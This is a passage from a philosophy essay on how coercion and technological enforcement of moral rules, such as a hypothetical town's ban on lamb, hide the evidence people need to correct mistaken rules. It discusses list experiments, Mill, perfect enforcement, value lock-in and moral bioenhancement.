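Direct questions also gave a false picture of who was unhappy. When asked directly, members of ethnic minorities were more likely than the Han majority to say they supported Xi, but in the list experiments their support was about 20 points lower than that of the Han. A government that relied on the direct answers would wrongly conclude that minorities, whom it treated worst, supported it more than the Han did.

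The researchers regard their estimates as the most support the government could have, since some respondents may still have worried about online surveillance. But list experiments can also make a leader look less popular than he is. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues ran them in Russia between late 2020 and mid-2022 for *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*. The results initially suggested that Vladimir Putin was 10 to 20 percentage points less popular than polls indicated, but placebo experiments showed that the method itself was probably lowering the estimates. Other list experiments in China have found much smaller gaps, or none, and an analysis of 21 studies in various autocracies found an average gap of 14 points. It is fairly well established that people in such countries overstate their support, but the size of the overstatement is still uncertain.

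People may also come to believe what they think everyone else believes. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues report experiments within four Russian surveys, which found that information about Putin's popularity could significantly change how many respondents supported him. If some of these changes were sincere, silence can remove objections as well as hide them from the government. A resident who never hears anyone criticise the ban on lamb may gradually stop doubting it, and then even a perfect list experiment would find no doubts.

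The town could solve part of this problem with a secret ballot, so that nobody has to fear the neighbours. The council would then learn how many people object to the fine, but not why. If most people still support it, the council may never hear about the farmer's sister and her anaemia, because telling that story would mean giving up anonymity.

### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe argued in 1998 that the repression a dictator uses to protect himself may make him less secure. People who fear him hide their discontent, so he knows less about who might try to remove him. Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma.

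In *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) examined this reasoning with a formal model. They point out that heavy repression also keeps the opposition from knowing how unpopular the dictator is. This may help him, since people who don't know they are in the majority are less likely to rise up. But he still risks sending out his police when there is no threat, or holding them back when there is one.

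*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* describes how repression can lead to worse decisions as well as worse information. In its model, repression reduces the immediate danger to a dictator but makes losing power worse for him. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty instead of competence, and makes more mistakes. Its examples include Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein's on Kuwait, in which the leader miscalculated and better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop him.

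A dictator who wants to stay in power needs different information from an enforcer who wants to know whether she is right. Good informers could tell the Shah exactly how many people hated him, and he could use this to arrest them without ever asking whether their complaints had merit. An enforcer who wants to correct her own mistakes also needs to know people's reasons for opposing her. Fear tends to hide both the number of opponents and their reasons, but a ruler has a much stronger incentive to find out the number.

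Unlike the Shah, members of the town council can lose their seats in an election. This gives them better information than he had, and a motive to use it. But a council with a safe majority has less need to know what the minority thinks.

### Mill and Anderson on experiments in living

Compulsion also prevents people from producing some of the evidence. A resident who has never tasted lamb has no experience of living on it to report or conceal.

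In the third chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill extended his defence of free discussion to conduct, and said that "the worth of different modes of life should be proved practically". In an experiment in living, people test a way of life by living it. Mill thought that young people should learn what earlier generations had found out. But he also thought that this experience might be too narrow, that people might have misinterpreted it, or that it might not suit a particular person. He expected few people to find a better way of living than the usual one, but everyone else could copy those who did, so society had to leave room for many experiments to get a few good ones.

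In *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1991) takes Mill's own life as the model of such an experiment. Mill's father brought him up on Jeremy Bentham's theory that pleasure is the only good and that pleasures differ only in amount. When Mill was twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about, and realised that he would not. He was depressed for months. The habit of analysis his father had taught him made it worse, and reading Wordsworth's poems helped him most. He later decided that some pleasures are better in kind than others, whatever the amounts.

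On Anderson's reading, Bentham's theory failed a test because it could neither explain Mill's crisis nor help him out of it, while a theory that included things like beauty and dignity could do both. Observation alone doesn't settle the matter, since a follower of Bentham could reply that Mill was overworked, or that poetry cheered him up simply by giving him more pleasure. But the results of scientific experiments often have several possible explanations too, and people choose the one that makes the best sense of everything they know.

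In *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living* (2024), the political theorist Eric Schliesser notes how first-personal Anderson's idea of an experiment is. Nobody could have discovered what was wrong with Mill's life by watching him, because from the outside he looked like a busy, successful young man. An enforcer who wants to learn from an experiment in living therefore needs honest reports from the people who live it, and people who fear punishment are unlikely to give them. But Mill's father had chosen this life for him, so people can learn from a life that others impose on them if they are later free to leave it and to say what it was like.

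Some experiments involve whole communities. In 1825 Robert Owen, a Welsh cotton manufacturer, bought the village of New Harmony, Indiana, to set up a community without private property. It broke up within about two years. An opponent of common ownership could take this as proof that it does not work, while a supporter could point out that Owen had let in almost anybody and was often away. One failure is weak evidence, but twenty failures under different founders would be much stronger evidence.

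In the dispute over lamb, experiments in living can show how a life goes for the people who live it. If meat-eaters live long and contented lives, this counts against the claim that eating meat makes people ill or callous. But it does not show whether lambs have a right not to be eaten, since the lambs are not the ones trying out the life. An experiment could still show the majority how lambs live on a careful farm, and whether farmers who know their animals come to think differently about killing them.

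### How many trials would change an enforcer's mind

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose there are two ways of life, A and B. The results of A are known, but nobody has tried B. An enforcer is 90 per cent sure that A is better. People who tried B would get mixed results, because some would be unlucky and others would be happy anywhere. Each trial would have a 60 per cent chance of indicating correctly which way of life is better, and would otherwise indicate the wrong one.

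The enforcer starts with odds of 9 to 1 that A is better. A trial favours B with probability 0.6 if B is better and 0.4 if A is better, so each trial that favours B divides her odds by 1.5, and each trial that favours A multiplies them by 1.5. Her confidence therefore depends only on how many more trials have favoured B than A.

| Trials favouring B, minus trials favouring A | Confidence that A is better |
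|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 6 | 44% |

Her confidence falls below one half once B leads by six results. If B is better, ten trials will on average produce six results for B and four for A, a lead of two, so a lead of six takes about 30 trials on average. Half the time it takes 22 or fewer, but a run of misleading results can make it take much longer.

If she bans B, her confidence stays at 90 per cent for as long as the ban lasts. Ten peaceful years under A give her no new evidence, though they may feel like confirmation, because she already knew how A turns out. If ten such enforcers are each 90 per cent sure about ten separate matters, and their confidence is justified, one of them is probably enforcing a mistake, and none of them will find out which one it is.

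An enforcer who starts out more confident takes longer to correct a mistake. One who is 99 per cent sure would need about 60 trials on average to change her mind, and one who is completely certain would not change it however many trials she saw. So the people most inclined to ban B would also need the most experience of it to learn that they were wrong.

Trials can also mislead the enforcer. If A is better, there is about a 9 per cent chance that the results will at some point push her confidence that A is better below one half. More trials of B would usually correct her mistake, unless by then she had become as intolerant of A as she used to be of B.

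The trials can also do harm. If B is worse than A, people have to live worse lives to provide the evidence, and if B is eating lamb and the majority is right, the lambs are harmed. An enforcer could accept the whole calculation and still decide that 30 trials are too many, because it shows only what she gives up by banning B, and she has to weigh that against the harm she expects the ban to prevent.

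### Evidence from other places and earlier times

A critic could object that no real enforcer is so isolated. The next town may allow B, or historians may know how people lived before the ban. The enforcer could also try exempting one district for two years or letting a few volunteers live as they like. Any of these would give her some evidence, so her confidence would not stay at 90 per cent for ever.

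This is a good objection to the claim that compulsion makes correction impossible, but evidence from elsewhere is usually less informative. The next town may have a milder climate, richer people or a different religion, and the enforcer can't be sure whether B or one of these differences produced the result. If B is better, and each outside case points to the truth with a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.6, she will need about 110 cases on average instead of 30. She will need even more if the cases are not independent, as when twenty villages have copied one founder's rules and made the same mistakes.

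She also has more excuses for ignoring evidence from elsewhere. She would have to explain away each of the farmer's neighbours who thrived on lamb, but if people thrive on it two hundred miles away, she can say that things are different there, and she may be right.

History helps most when the enforcer has banned something people used to do openly. The town ate lamb for centuries, so the unfamiliar way of life is the one the majority wants. This strengthens the objection, because compulsion sometimes creates an experiment. Until the council imposed its fine, nobody knew what the town would be like if hardly anyone ate meat.

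That experiment has some value, but it is a poor one in two ways. It tests life without meat under threat of a fine, so if people are unhappy, the council can't tell whether they miss lamb or resent the council. And because everyone has to take part, there is nobody in the town to compare them with. If the council had instead persuaded half of its residents to give up meat, it would have had volunteers, a comparison group and fewer reasons for anybody to lie. People who choose to give up meat differ from those who don't, so this would not have been a proper scientific trial, but the council would have learned more from it.

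### Whether power makes people worse listeners

All this evidence is useless to an enforcer who ignores it. The earlier comparison of fines and argument suggested that people who can get their way without convincing anyone have less reason to listen. Some psychologists think power also makes them less inclined to listen.

Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, asked 107 students to guess the weights of three people from photographs. Each student then wrote four or five sentences about a time when they had power over someone, a time when someone had power over them, or their last trip to the supermarket. They then guessed the same weights again, but could now see another person's guesses, all within 5 per cent of the right answer. The researchers paid them a dollar for each guess that was close enough.

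Tost and colleagues measured how far the students moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 70 kilos, sees another person's guess of 80 and settles on 75 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. That weight is about right if both people are equally well informed. Students who had written about having power ignored the advice completely in 65.6 per cent of their guesses. The figure was 34.2 per cent for those who had written about the supermarket, and 25.7 per cent for those who had written about someone having power over them.

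Two more experiments varied how good the adviser was. In the second, 132 students guessed how much money was in jars of coins, and some learned that their adviser had practised. In the third, 199 people guessed weights again, with advice from either an average performer or one in the top 5 per cent. The table shows how often participants ignored the advice completely.

| Adviser | Participants who recalled having power | Participants who recalled lacking it |
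|---|---|---|
| Had not practised (second experiment) | 67.7% | 23.3% |
| Had practised (second experiment) | 75.5% | 9.4% |
| Average performer (third experiment) | 53.3% | 31.0% |
| Top 5% (third experiment) | 56.0% | 6.7% |

People who recalled lacking power paid more attention to better advisers, but those who recalled having power did not. In the third experiment, those who recalled having power also felt more competitive when the adviser was an expert, and people who felt more competitive were more confident of their guesses and used the advice less. Tost and colleagues think that powerful people take an expert's advice as a challenge to their position. In a fourth experiment, the researchers encouraged some powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisers, and these participants gave more weight to experts than to novices.

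If this is true of moral questions, an enforcer is most likely to dismiss the critics who know most. But there are several reasons to be careful with these results. Data in other papers by the second author, Francesca Gino, have come under scrutiny. Some of her co-authors then set up a project called Many Co-Authors to record where the data for all her joint articles came from. They emailed 143 co-authors about 138 papers and publish the answers without checking them. Scrutiny of her other papers does not show that anything is wrong with this one, but it makes independent evidence more important.

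The effects are also surprisingly large for such a brief exercise. In the second experiment, students who wrote five sentences about having been in charge of somebody were about eight times as likely to ignore a practised adviser as those who wrote about being powerless. Other psychologists have been unable to reproduce many well-known effects of brief prompts like this, so the true effect may be much smaller, or close to zero.

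Researchers who took no part in these experiments had reached a similar conclusion in 2011 by partly different methods. In the first of their four studies, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and co-workers rated those who felt more powerful as taking less advice. This evidence comes from real workplaces, but it can't show which came first, because people who ignore advice may be more likely to rise to the top. In two of the other studies, the researchers manipulated participants' power and found the same pattern. In the second of these, the more powerful participants also made less accurate final judgements. The four studies support the general claim, but they did not repeat the 2012 experiments exactly, and the same journal published both papers within months of each other.

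The participants were guessing weights and sums of money, not enforcing a moral view, and their only reason to care whether their adviser was right was that they might earn a few dollars. An enforcer who gives way to a critic may have to admit that she has punished people for nothing, which would probably make her listen even less than they did. On the other hand, a councillor must defend the fine at the next meeting, which might make her listen more than participants who didn't have to explain their guesses to anybody.

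It is also unclear who in the town would feel powerful. A resident who casts one vote in several thousand for the fine may not feel that she controls anyone. The inspector who issues the fines and the leader of the council probably do feel that way, and they are the people the farmer has to convince if he wants an exemption for his sister.

Powerful people may also hear less because others say less to them. *When Power Makes Others Speechless*, by the same three researchers, Tost, Gino and Larrick, reports that leaders who felt powerful talked more, and that their teams communicated less and then performed worse. This happened only when the leader held a formal position, because the effect depended on others deferring to the leader. The findings call for the same caution as the experiments on advice, but the council could easily act on them by asking someone with no authority over the farmers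 to chair its meetings and by letting the farmers speak first.

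## Rules built into technology so that they cannot be broken

After ten years, some people in the town still buy lamb and pay the fine, so the council orders every shop to install a till that recognises meat and blocks the sale. This is technical control, which the legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls technological management. In *Punitive and preventive justice in an era of profiling, smart prediction* (2019), Beyleveld and Brownsword use the term for technology that either forces people to do something or stops them from doing it. Their examples include concrete barriers that keep vans off pavements and supermarket trolleys that lock when pushed out of bounds.

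A customer who faces a fine for buying meat may obey because she accepts the council's case against meat or because she wants to keep her money. A till that blocks the sale gives her neither kind of reason, because it works whatever she decides. In *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, the law professor Michael Rich (2013) describes this as the difference between telling people that they "shouldn't" and arranging things so that they "can't". Even perfect policing falls under "shouldn't", because people can still break the rule. If a camera photographs every car that runs a red light, punishment is certain, but a driver with a dying passenger can still choose to go through, which a device that applies the brakes would prevent.

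### What follows when someone breaks a rule

If the till blocks the sale of lamb, the butcher's daughter cannot test the rule by breaking it. If she only faces a fine, she can buy a leg of lamb anyway, and if the council takes her to court, she can explain why to magistrates who have to listen. If they acquit her, the council learns that people outside its own ranks doubt the rule or the evidence. If they convict her, she can appeal, and the local paper can print her argument either way. Meanwhile, her neighbours can see that she eats lamb on Sundays and is neither ill nor cruel.

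| What the rule produces | Ordinary fine | Fine that catches every buyer | Till that blocks every sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | Many, some of them secret | Only those willing to pay | None |
| Prosecutions | Some, at the council's discretion | One for every sale | None |
| Test cases | Any defendant can bring one | Any defendant can bring one | Only if someone sues the council |
| Acquittals | Possible | Possible | None, since nobody stands trial |
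| Lives that contradict the rule | Visible to friends, sometimes to everyone | A few, all known to the council | Only in other towns or in memory |

Some bad laws have ended because people convicted of breaking them challenged their convictions. Mildred and Richard Loving brought down Virginia's ban on interracial marriage this way in 1967, as John Lawrence and Tyron Garner did Texas's ban on gay sex in 2003. Rich concludes that breaking an unjust law may be the most effective way to challenge it, or the only one, but often there are other ways. A Minnesota court struck down that state's sodomy law in 2001 in a civil suit, with nobody on trial, and the butcher could likewise sue over the order to install the till.

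But people sue only when they know that someone has restricted them. Rich worries that people may not realise that the government has removed an option, or may not notice that it is missing at all. A child who grew up with the tills might assume that shops don't sell lamb.

Beyleveld and Brownsword take another example from the writer Evgeny Morozov. In Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, a bus driver was adjusting the line between the white and Black sections as the bus filled, and he asked Rosa Parks to give up her seat. She refused. Morozov imagines a bus with sensors and facial recognition that would have allocated the seats efficiently from the start. Nobody would have asked Parks to move, so she would have had nothing to refuse. Calo (2010), in *(Im)Perfect Enforcement*, makes the same point about Henry David Thoreau, who could not have withheld a tax that came straight out of his pay. Black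 residents could still have boycotted an efficient bus, as they boycotted the real ones for more than a year, but Parks's arrest was what set off that boycott.

The council could try to recover some of the lost information by having the tills count blocked sales. The count would fall as people stopped trying, whether or not they had changed their minds. It would also include people who never meant to break the rule. As Rich points out, people who know that a device will stop anything illegal no longer need to be careful, so an attempt is weak evidence of what they wanted. A customer who isn't sure whether a pie contains lamb can take it to the counter and see whether the till blocks the sale.

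Real tills would sometimes fail, which might mislead the majority further. Rich expects that the people who get round such devices will tend to be the most skilled and determined. The majority would no longer see neighbours eating a Sunday roast. The only meat-eaters they saw would be smugglers and people who tamper with tills, so they might conclude that meat-eaters are bad people.

### Marlinspike's argument and the history of marijuana

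Moxie Marlinspike, a developer of privacy software, argues in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013) that the recent legalisation of marijuana in Colorado and Washington, and of same-sex marriage in Minnesota, had depended on lawbreaking. He imagines that the police had caught and jailed every offender in those states since the 1850s. He asks how people could then have decided to allow marijuana if nobody had ever used it, or same-sex marriage if nobody had ever seen a same-sex relationship. He doesn't think free speech would have been enough, because "we can only desire based on what we know".

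The security expert Bruce Schneier (2018) similarly writes in *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression* that someone had to try marijuana and find that it wasn't really harmful before its use could become a counterculture and then a political movement. He admits that the full story is more complicated.

Perfect enforcement of marijuana laws would still have left Americans with some experience of the drug, because it was not always illegal, as a reader on the forum MetaFilter pointed out in a discussion called *I think it should actually be possible to break the law* (2016). Neither Colorado nor Washington banned marijuana until the twentieth century, and American doctors prescribed cannabis medicines until a federal tax law of 1937 made this impractical. By 2012, however, few voters were old enough to remember that time.

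The case of Robert Randall supports Marlinspike better. Randall was losing his sight to glaucoma, and in the early 1970s he noticed that his vision improved when he smoked marijuana. The police found his plants in 1975, and he was prosecuted. He argued that he had needed the drug to save his sight, and the court acquitted him in 1976. The federal government then began to supply him with marijuana legally, and he spent years campaigning for other patients. Californians voted to allow medical marijuana in 1996, sixteen years before Colorado and Washington legalised recreational use. Randall could not have broken the law, won a test case or become a public counterexample to the ban if he had been unable to get the drug.

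In 1971, researchers in Los Angeles reported from authorised experiments that marijuana lowers pressure in the eye. A government that perfectly enforced a ban on marijuana could still have learned this by exempting a laboratory, but it would have found it harder to learn how ordinary users fared over many years. By the time of the 2012 votes on legalisation, more than a third of American adults had tried marijuana, and many of the others knew someone who had. Voters could see that some people had smoked at weekends for twenty years and kept their jobs, which an experiment with a few volunteers could not have shown them.

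Marlinspike overstates his case if he means that reform would have been impossible without lawbreaking. Laboratory studies and reports from the Netherlands, where the authorities have tolerated small sales of cannabis since the 1970s, might eventually have persuaded Americans, though probably much later. Correction was also slow even though people could break the law. The first state votes for full legalisation came 75 years after the federal law, and the police made millions of arrests in between.

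His other example has a similar weakness. A law against sex between men does not stop a man from saying whom he loves, and by 2013 Minnesotans could look at Massachusetts, where same-sex couples had been marrying since 2004. If every state and country had enforced the old laws perfectly, Minnesotans would have had no such couples to observe.

### Mistakes that the device repeats

*Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement*, by the law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2008), describes three ways to enforce rules through devices that stay connected to their makers. In preemption, the designer rules out the unwanted act in advance. In specific injunction, the maker changes a device that people already own. For example, in 2006 a Texas court ordered the television company EchoStar to disable the recording function in millions of customers' boxes because the boxes infringed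 a patent, although the order was put on hold during an appeal. In surveillance, the device reports what its owner does. The council's till could enforce rules in all three ways if it were online.

Zittrain warns that a stronger power to enforce orders will also be used to enforce mistaken ones. Programmers may also make mistakes when they turn a law into software. The American government once sponsored a service to help Iranians get round their government's internet censorship. The service was also supposed to keep out pornography, so it blocked every site with "ass" in its name, including usembassy.state.gov. The town's tills might similarly block the sale of cat food. An inspector would see the mistake at once, but every till would keep blocking it until somebody changed the program.

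On the other hand, somebody could change the program overnight. A rule in software can be easier to reverse than one that depends on training inspectors and closing slaughterhouses. But the council lacks the evidence that it ought to reverse the rule. Zittrain makes the related point that deleting illegal material from everyone's devices can make it hard for people to reconsider the decision, or even discuss it, because they can no longer see the material.

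In *The right to break the law?*, Custers (2023) argues that disobedience sometimes signals that a rule is unfair or out of date, and that perfect enforcement hides this signal. He compares lawbreaking to genetic mutation. Most mutations do no good, but a species without variation can't adapt. A legal system likewise needs some deviation so that courts and legislators have alternatives to choose from. For example, many Western countries stopped enforcing their blasphemy laws in the 1970s and 1980s and later repealed them.

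The comparison is limited because, as Custers says, evolution favours whatever survives, which need not be better. A rule could therefore outlast its rivals without anyone having corrected anything. The blasphemy laws could also be used to argue the opposite, because when the police ignore a law, hardly anyone suffers from it, so hardly anyone bothers to repeal it. Anchoring Truths' *The False Allure of Perfect Enforcement* suggests that frustration with perfectly enforced bad laws could push politicians to improve them. Ulysses Grant made a similar argument in his 1869 inaugural address, promising to enforce good and bad laws alike because he believed strict enforcement was the surest way to get bad ones repealed.

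People can show what is wrong with a rule built into technology without breaking it. In the 1970s the US federal government briefly required new cars to have an interlock that stopped them from starting unless people had fastened their seat belts. According to Rich, the public complained of "Big Brotherism" and Congress banned the requirement.

But those drivers knew what was stopping them, remembered cars without the device, and were numerous enough to frighten Congress. The town's meat-eaters are a minority, and their memories will fade. Strict enforcement probably speeds up correction when a rule annoys most voters and slows it down when the rule affects only a few people whom the others rarely meet.

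### Whether people stop judging for themselves

Correction also depends on people who can think about right and wrong, and some writers believe technological management would weaken this ability. In *Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue* (2010), Ian Kerr discusses software that stops people from copying films or printing electronic books. He points out that a lock permits as well as restricts, since whoever holds the key decides who may do what and on which terms. Digital locks can automate these decisions, and Kerr calls the result automated permissions.

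Kerr draws on the old idea that people become good by practice. They develop practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for, by making choices and sometimes choosing badly. If locks removed most of these choices, people would have less chance and less desire to develop it. Beyleveld and Brownsword borrow a thought experiment with a similar lesson from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly that citizens hardly notice them and almost never do wrong, but have no idea why their way of acting is good.

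Such citizens would be poor critics of their own laws, because they would obey wrong laws just as reliably and be just as unable to say why. But Kerr and Vallor both have in mind a world full of such devices. A single till that blocks lamb leaves the townspeople thousands of other moral choices, and a locked front door doesn't stop anyone from understanding why burglary is wrong. Neither the argument nor the thought experiment settles the factual question of whether a large number of these devices would dull people's judgement.

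The till would also affect people who agree with the council. Beyleveld and Brownsword note that people who obey for moral reasons can no longer show it, and may stop thinking of obeying as a moral requirement. With a fine, the council could at least see that the teacher walked past a butcher's window every day without going in. But everyone buys the same amount of lamb when the till enforces the rule, so the council can't tell from the sales figures how many people it has convinced.

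### The case for making some crimes impossible

Rich takes these drawbacks seriously, but he also thinks the benefits can be large. The most obvious is fewer victims. A drunk driver's trial may teach the public a great deal, but only after he has run someone over. The would-be offender also stays out of prison, and his children keep a parent at home. The state saves the cost of investigating, trying and imprisoning him.

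Such devices may also be fairer than policing. Police officers choose whom to stop, prosecutors whom to charge and judges how severely to punish, and race or personal dislike can influence any of these choices. Police also stop and search many people who have done nothing wrong. A till applies the same rule to every customer, so no inspector has to decide whose shopping bag looks suspicious. Juries and inspectors can use their discretion to spare people from a bad rule, but they can also use it to enforce a good rule only against people they dislike.

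Rich's main example is drunk driving. In America, publicity and tougher penalties had cut deaths for years, but progress slowed in the mid-1990s, and drunk drivers were still killing thousands of people a year. He discusses a system the government and carmakers were then developing that would measure alcohol in the driver's breath or through the skin, without the driver having to blow into a tube. It would stop drunk people from driving and hardly trouble anyone else.

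A device that prevents drunk driving seems to do little to stop people from correcting their moral mistakes. People have driven drunk for as long as there have been cars, so the effects are well known, and almost nobody defends it. But the legal alcohol limit might still be wrong. Rich cites critics who consider the drunk-driving laws unjust or bad policy, and the limit is 0.08 per cent in most American states but 0.05 in Utah and much of Europe. People can be certain that drunk driving is wrong and still have something to learn about what limit the device should enforce.

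Beyleveld and Brownsword reach a similar position from a theory of rights. They think everyone must respect the conditions people need in order to act at all, such as life and physical safety, and that technology may protect these conditions if people continue to understand why it does so. They see no general reason to treat such technology as a last resort. But they think it probably should be a last resort where there is reasonable doubt about whether a measure protects those conditions, because it would force conscientious objectors to act against their consciences or leave them no way to show that they object.

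The barriers that keep vans off pavements pass this test. So do the litter bins that New York bolted down to prevent theft, which Calo offers as an apparently harmless case. The lamb till fails because reasonable people disagree about lamb. If the majority denies that the disagreement is reasonable, it is judging its own case, which Popper warned against.

### Interlocks and speed assistance in 2026

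The alcohol interlock, a device already in some cars, shows how much the details matter. It is a breath tester that lets the engine start only if the driver's reading is below a set level. In 2026, as when Rich wrote, interlocks in America are used mainly for people already caught driving drunk. A federal law of 2021 told regulators to require technology against drunk driving in all new cars, but they missed the November 2024 deadline for writing the rule. The European Union requires new cars to be easy to fit with an interlock, but does not require anyone to fit one.

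Intelligent speed assistance is milder but reaches far more people. Every new car sold in the European Union since July 2024 must have it. The system works out the speed limit from cameras, maps or both. If the driver goes too fast, it warns them with a sound or vibration, pushes back against the accelerator, or gently slows the car. The driver can override it by pressing harder on the pedal, or switch it off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts.

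The two devices leave room for correction in different ways. A driver can't lawfully overrule a court-ordered interlock at the time, even in an emergency. But he could contest the charge before it was installed, and the order usually ends after a fixed period, so Rich does not count it as making a crime impossible in his sense. Speed assistance applies without a hearing to drivers who have done nothing wrong, for as long as they own the car. But they can ignore it whenever they think it is mistaken, though they still risk an ordinary speeding fine, which they can dispute in court. Drivers can therefore still break the speed limit, and all the entries in the first column of the table still apply.

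### What overrides, appeals and expiry dates restore

An override lets people break the rule, which restores some of the evidence that the rule may be wrong. If thousands of drivers overrule their cars on the same stretch of road, the map may be out of date or the limit too low. They may also just be in a hurry, so someone would have to investigate. The European law goes some way towards collecting this evidence by requiring a report by July 2027 on how well its safety systems work and how convenient people find them.

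The town could add a button to its tills that lets a customer buy lamb anyway and fines her for it. The till would then do little more than issue fines efficiently, and some of the majority would ask what it was for. It would still prevent impulsive and accidental purchases, while people who had thought about it and disagreed could act on their view in public.

Overrides do harm when they let people break a rule that is right. Rich considers a husband who has been drinking and whose wife goes into labour. An emergency bypass would let him drive her to hospital, but it would also let every drunk drive who felt sure he had a good reason, and drunk people are bad judges of this. Rich leaves the question open. The case for an override is weaker when the case for the rule is stronger and when the people who want to break it have worse judgement.

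Appeals record people's reasons, which overrides don't. The farmer's sister could tell a panel about her anaemia, and the panel would have to explain its decision in writing. If forty people appealed on medical grounds in a year, the council would know that its rule had a problem. An appeal can also correct an absurd result, as in Custers's example of a speed camera that fines a man for rushing his wife to hospital in labour, which only a court can correct. But appeals help only those who know that a device has blocked them, know whom to complain to, and have the time to do it. Custers thinks that people often lack this knowledge when a private company sets the rule. A panel may also grant exemptions to sick people without ever considering whether the rule is right for everyone else.

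If the order to install the tills lasts until it is repealed, the minority needs to win a majority on the council to end it. With a five-year expiry date, the order's supporters need a majority to keep it, so they have to defend it again to people who may not have heard the original debate. The council may still renew it with little thought, as the American Congress did several times with surveillance powers that it had passed in 2001 with an expiry date.

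An expiry date produces no evidence if the council renews the order the day before it lapses. Councillors would learn more if the order had to lapse for a year before they could renew it, or if one district switched off the rule in its tills. Since such a trial does harm if the rule is right, the council should keep it small, and nobody should run one for a rule against murder.

### Value lock-in

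The harder a rule is to correct, the longer a mistake in it lasts. Suppose a mistaken rule has a 5 per cent chance of being corrected each year. It will last 20 years on average. If technology hides most of the evidence of the mistake and the chance falls to 0.1 per cent, the average rises to 1,000 years. If the chance is zero, the rule lasts as long as there is anyone to enforce it. This is value lock-in, in which one set of values governs for so long that it can no longer be revised.

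In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill treats value lock-in as one of the main dangers facing humanity. His historical example is China, where many schools of philosophy competed until the Qin dynasty united the country in 221 BC and tried to suppress rival ideas. The Qin fell after fifteen years, but a later dynasty made Confucianism the official doctrine, and it kept a leading place for most of the next two thousand years. Even so, scholars reinterpreted it, rebels overthrew dynasties, and other religions spread. Rulers had to rely on officials and soldiers who could disobey them and who eventually died.

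MacAskill fears that advanced artificial intelligence could remove these limits. Software doesn't age, and people can copy it exactly, so a system built to pursue certain goals could go on pursuing them indefinitely. Klaus Günther considers a nearer prospect in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*. He examines the expectation that AI will control people's behaviour so well that nobody breaks the law, and asks what this would do to a democratic state. Zittrain pointed out in 2008 that technology built for enforcement in a free country works equally well in one that isn't free. The town's tills would work just as efficiently for a council that had abolished elections as for the one that installed them, and the new council wouldn't need inspectors to agree with it.

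The tills are far from lock-in, because voters can replace the council, the next town sells lamb, and old people remember what it tasted like. Lock-in would require all these routes to correction to close and stay closed, and a government would probably have to control much more than shopping to do that. But it could close them one at a time, each for a reason that seemed good. Rich has a similar worry on a smaller scale, that if a device against drunk driving works well and bothers nobody, people may look less carefully at later devices.

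MacAskill wants humanity to keep its options open, let societies with different values coexist, and let the better ideas win people over gradually. He recognises a paradox in this, because a world that stays open to new values may have to fix some rules in place, such as those that protect free speech and prevent any one group from taking over. The town would face a small version of the same problem if it passed a law requiring an override on every till, because a later council that was sure of itself would want to repeal that law first.

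## Changing what people want instead of arguing with them

The tills stop people in the town from buying lamb, but many of them still want it, and people who can't have what they want tend to keep asking why. The council could end the questions by giving everyone the drug that removes the appetite for meat.

Since about 2008, philosophers have debated a more ambitious version of this idea called moral bioenhancement, which means using drugs, implants or genetic change to make people behave or feel more morally. Savulescu, Douglas and Persson, in *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, define a moral enhancement as something that makes a person more likely to do the right thing for the right reasons. They accept that what qualifies depends on which account of morality is correct. So the town's drug could be an enhancement only if the majority was right about lamb, and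 the council could hand it out without settling whether the majority was right.

### Why Persson and Savulescu call for it

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, the best-known advocates of moral bioenhancement, argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that human beings now have the means to wipe out life on Earth, and that moral education is probably too weak to ensure that nobody uses them. It is also easier to harm people than to help them. A few people with an engineered virus could kill more in a month than a good doctor saves in a lifetime.

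Persson and Savulescu's 2012 book *Unfit for the Future* also discusses climate change. As Huang explains in *Who's afraid of Perfectionist Moral Enhancement?*, they think many people know they ought to live differently but don't, which suggests that these people lack motivation rather than arguments. They therefore want researchers to look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think governments should seriously consider giving everybody any such treatment that proves safe and effective.

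Sparrow (2014) argues in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that giving moral bioenhancement only to volunteers would not be enough. People who hate the government are among the least likely to volunteer, and people too selfish to cut their own emissions would probably leave the treatment to others. Sparrow thinks an effective programme would need something like drugs in the drinking water.

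There is little evidence that any drug could do this. Savulescu and colleagues cite one experiment in which people who had inhaled oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, trusted a partner with more money, and another in which people who had taken an antidepressant divided money more equally. But they acknowledge that oxytocin may make people less cooperative towards outsiders. In 2015, researchers repeated a well-known oxytocin experiment and did not get the same result.

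### The God Machine

In 2012 Savulescu and Persson also imagined a far more powerful technology, the God Machine. It is a computer that monitors every mental state of every human being and can alter any of them within nanoseconds. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe how it works:

- It acts only to prevent grossly immoral behaviour, such as murder, torture and rape.
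- It acts when someone is about to decide to do one of these things, or immediately after they have decided.
- It makes them change their mind or forget the whole idea.
- They do not notice that it has done anything.

The machine does not prevent lesser wrongs such as petty theft. Persson and Savulescu think that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself, and that only preventing something worse can justify it.

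Savulescu and colleagues describe a version set in 2100, when governments have implanted a communication device in every newborn's earlobe. A government company learns to use the devices to detect and change intentions. It intervenes only when someone has formed the intention to kill and would otherwise certainly act on it, and the would-be killer believes she has had second thoughts. After some controversy over whether to include adultery and cheating in exams, the government limits the technology to acts that would have led to prison, and then abolishes prisons.

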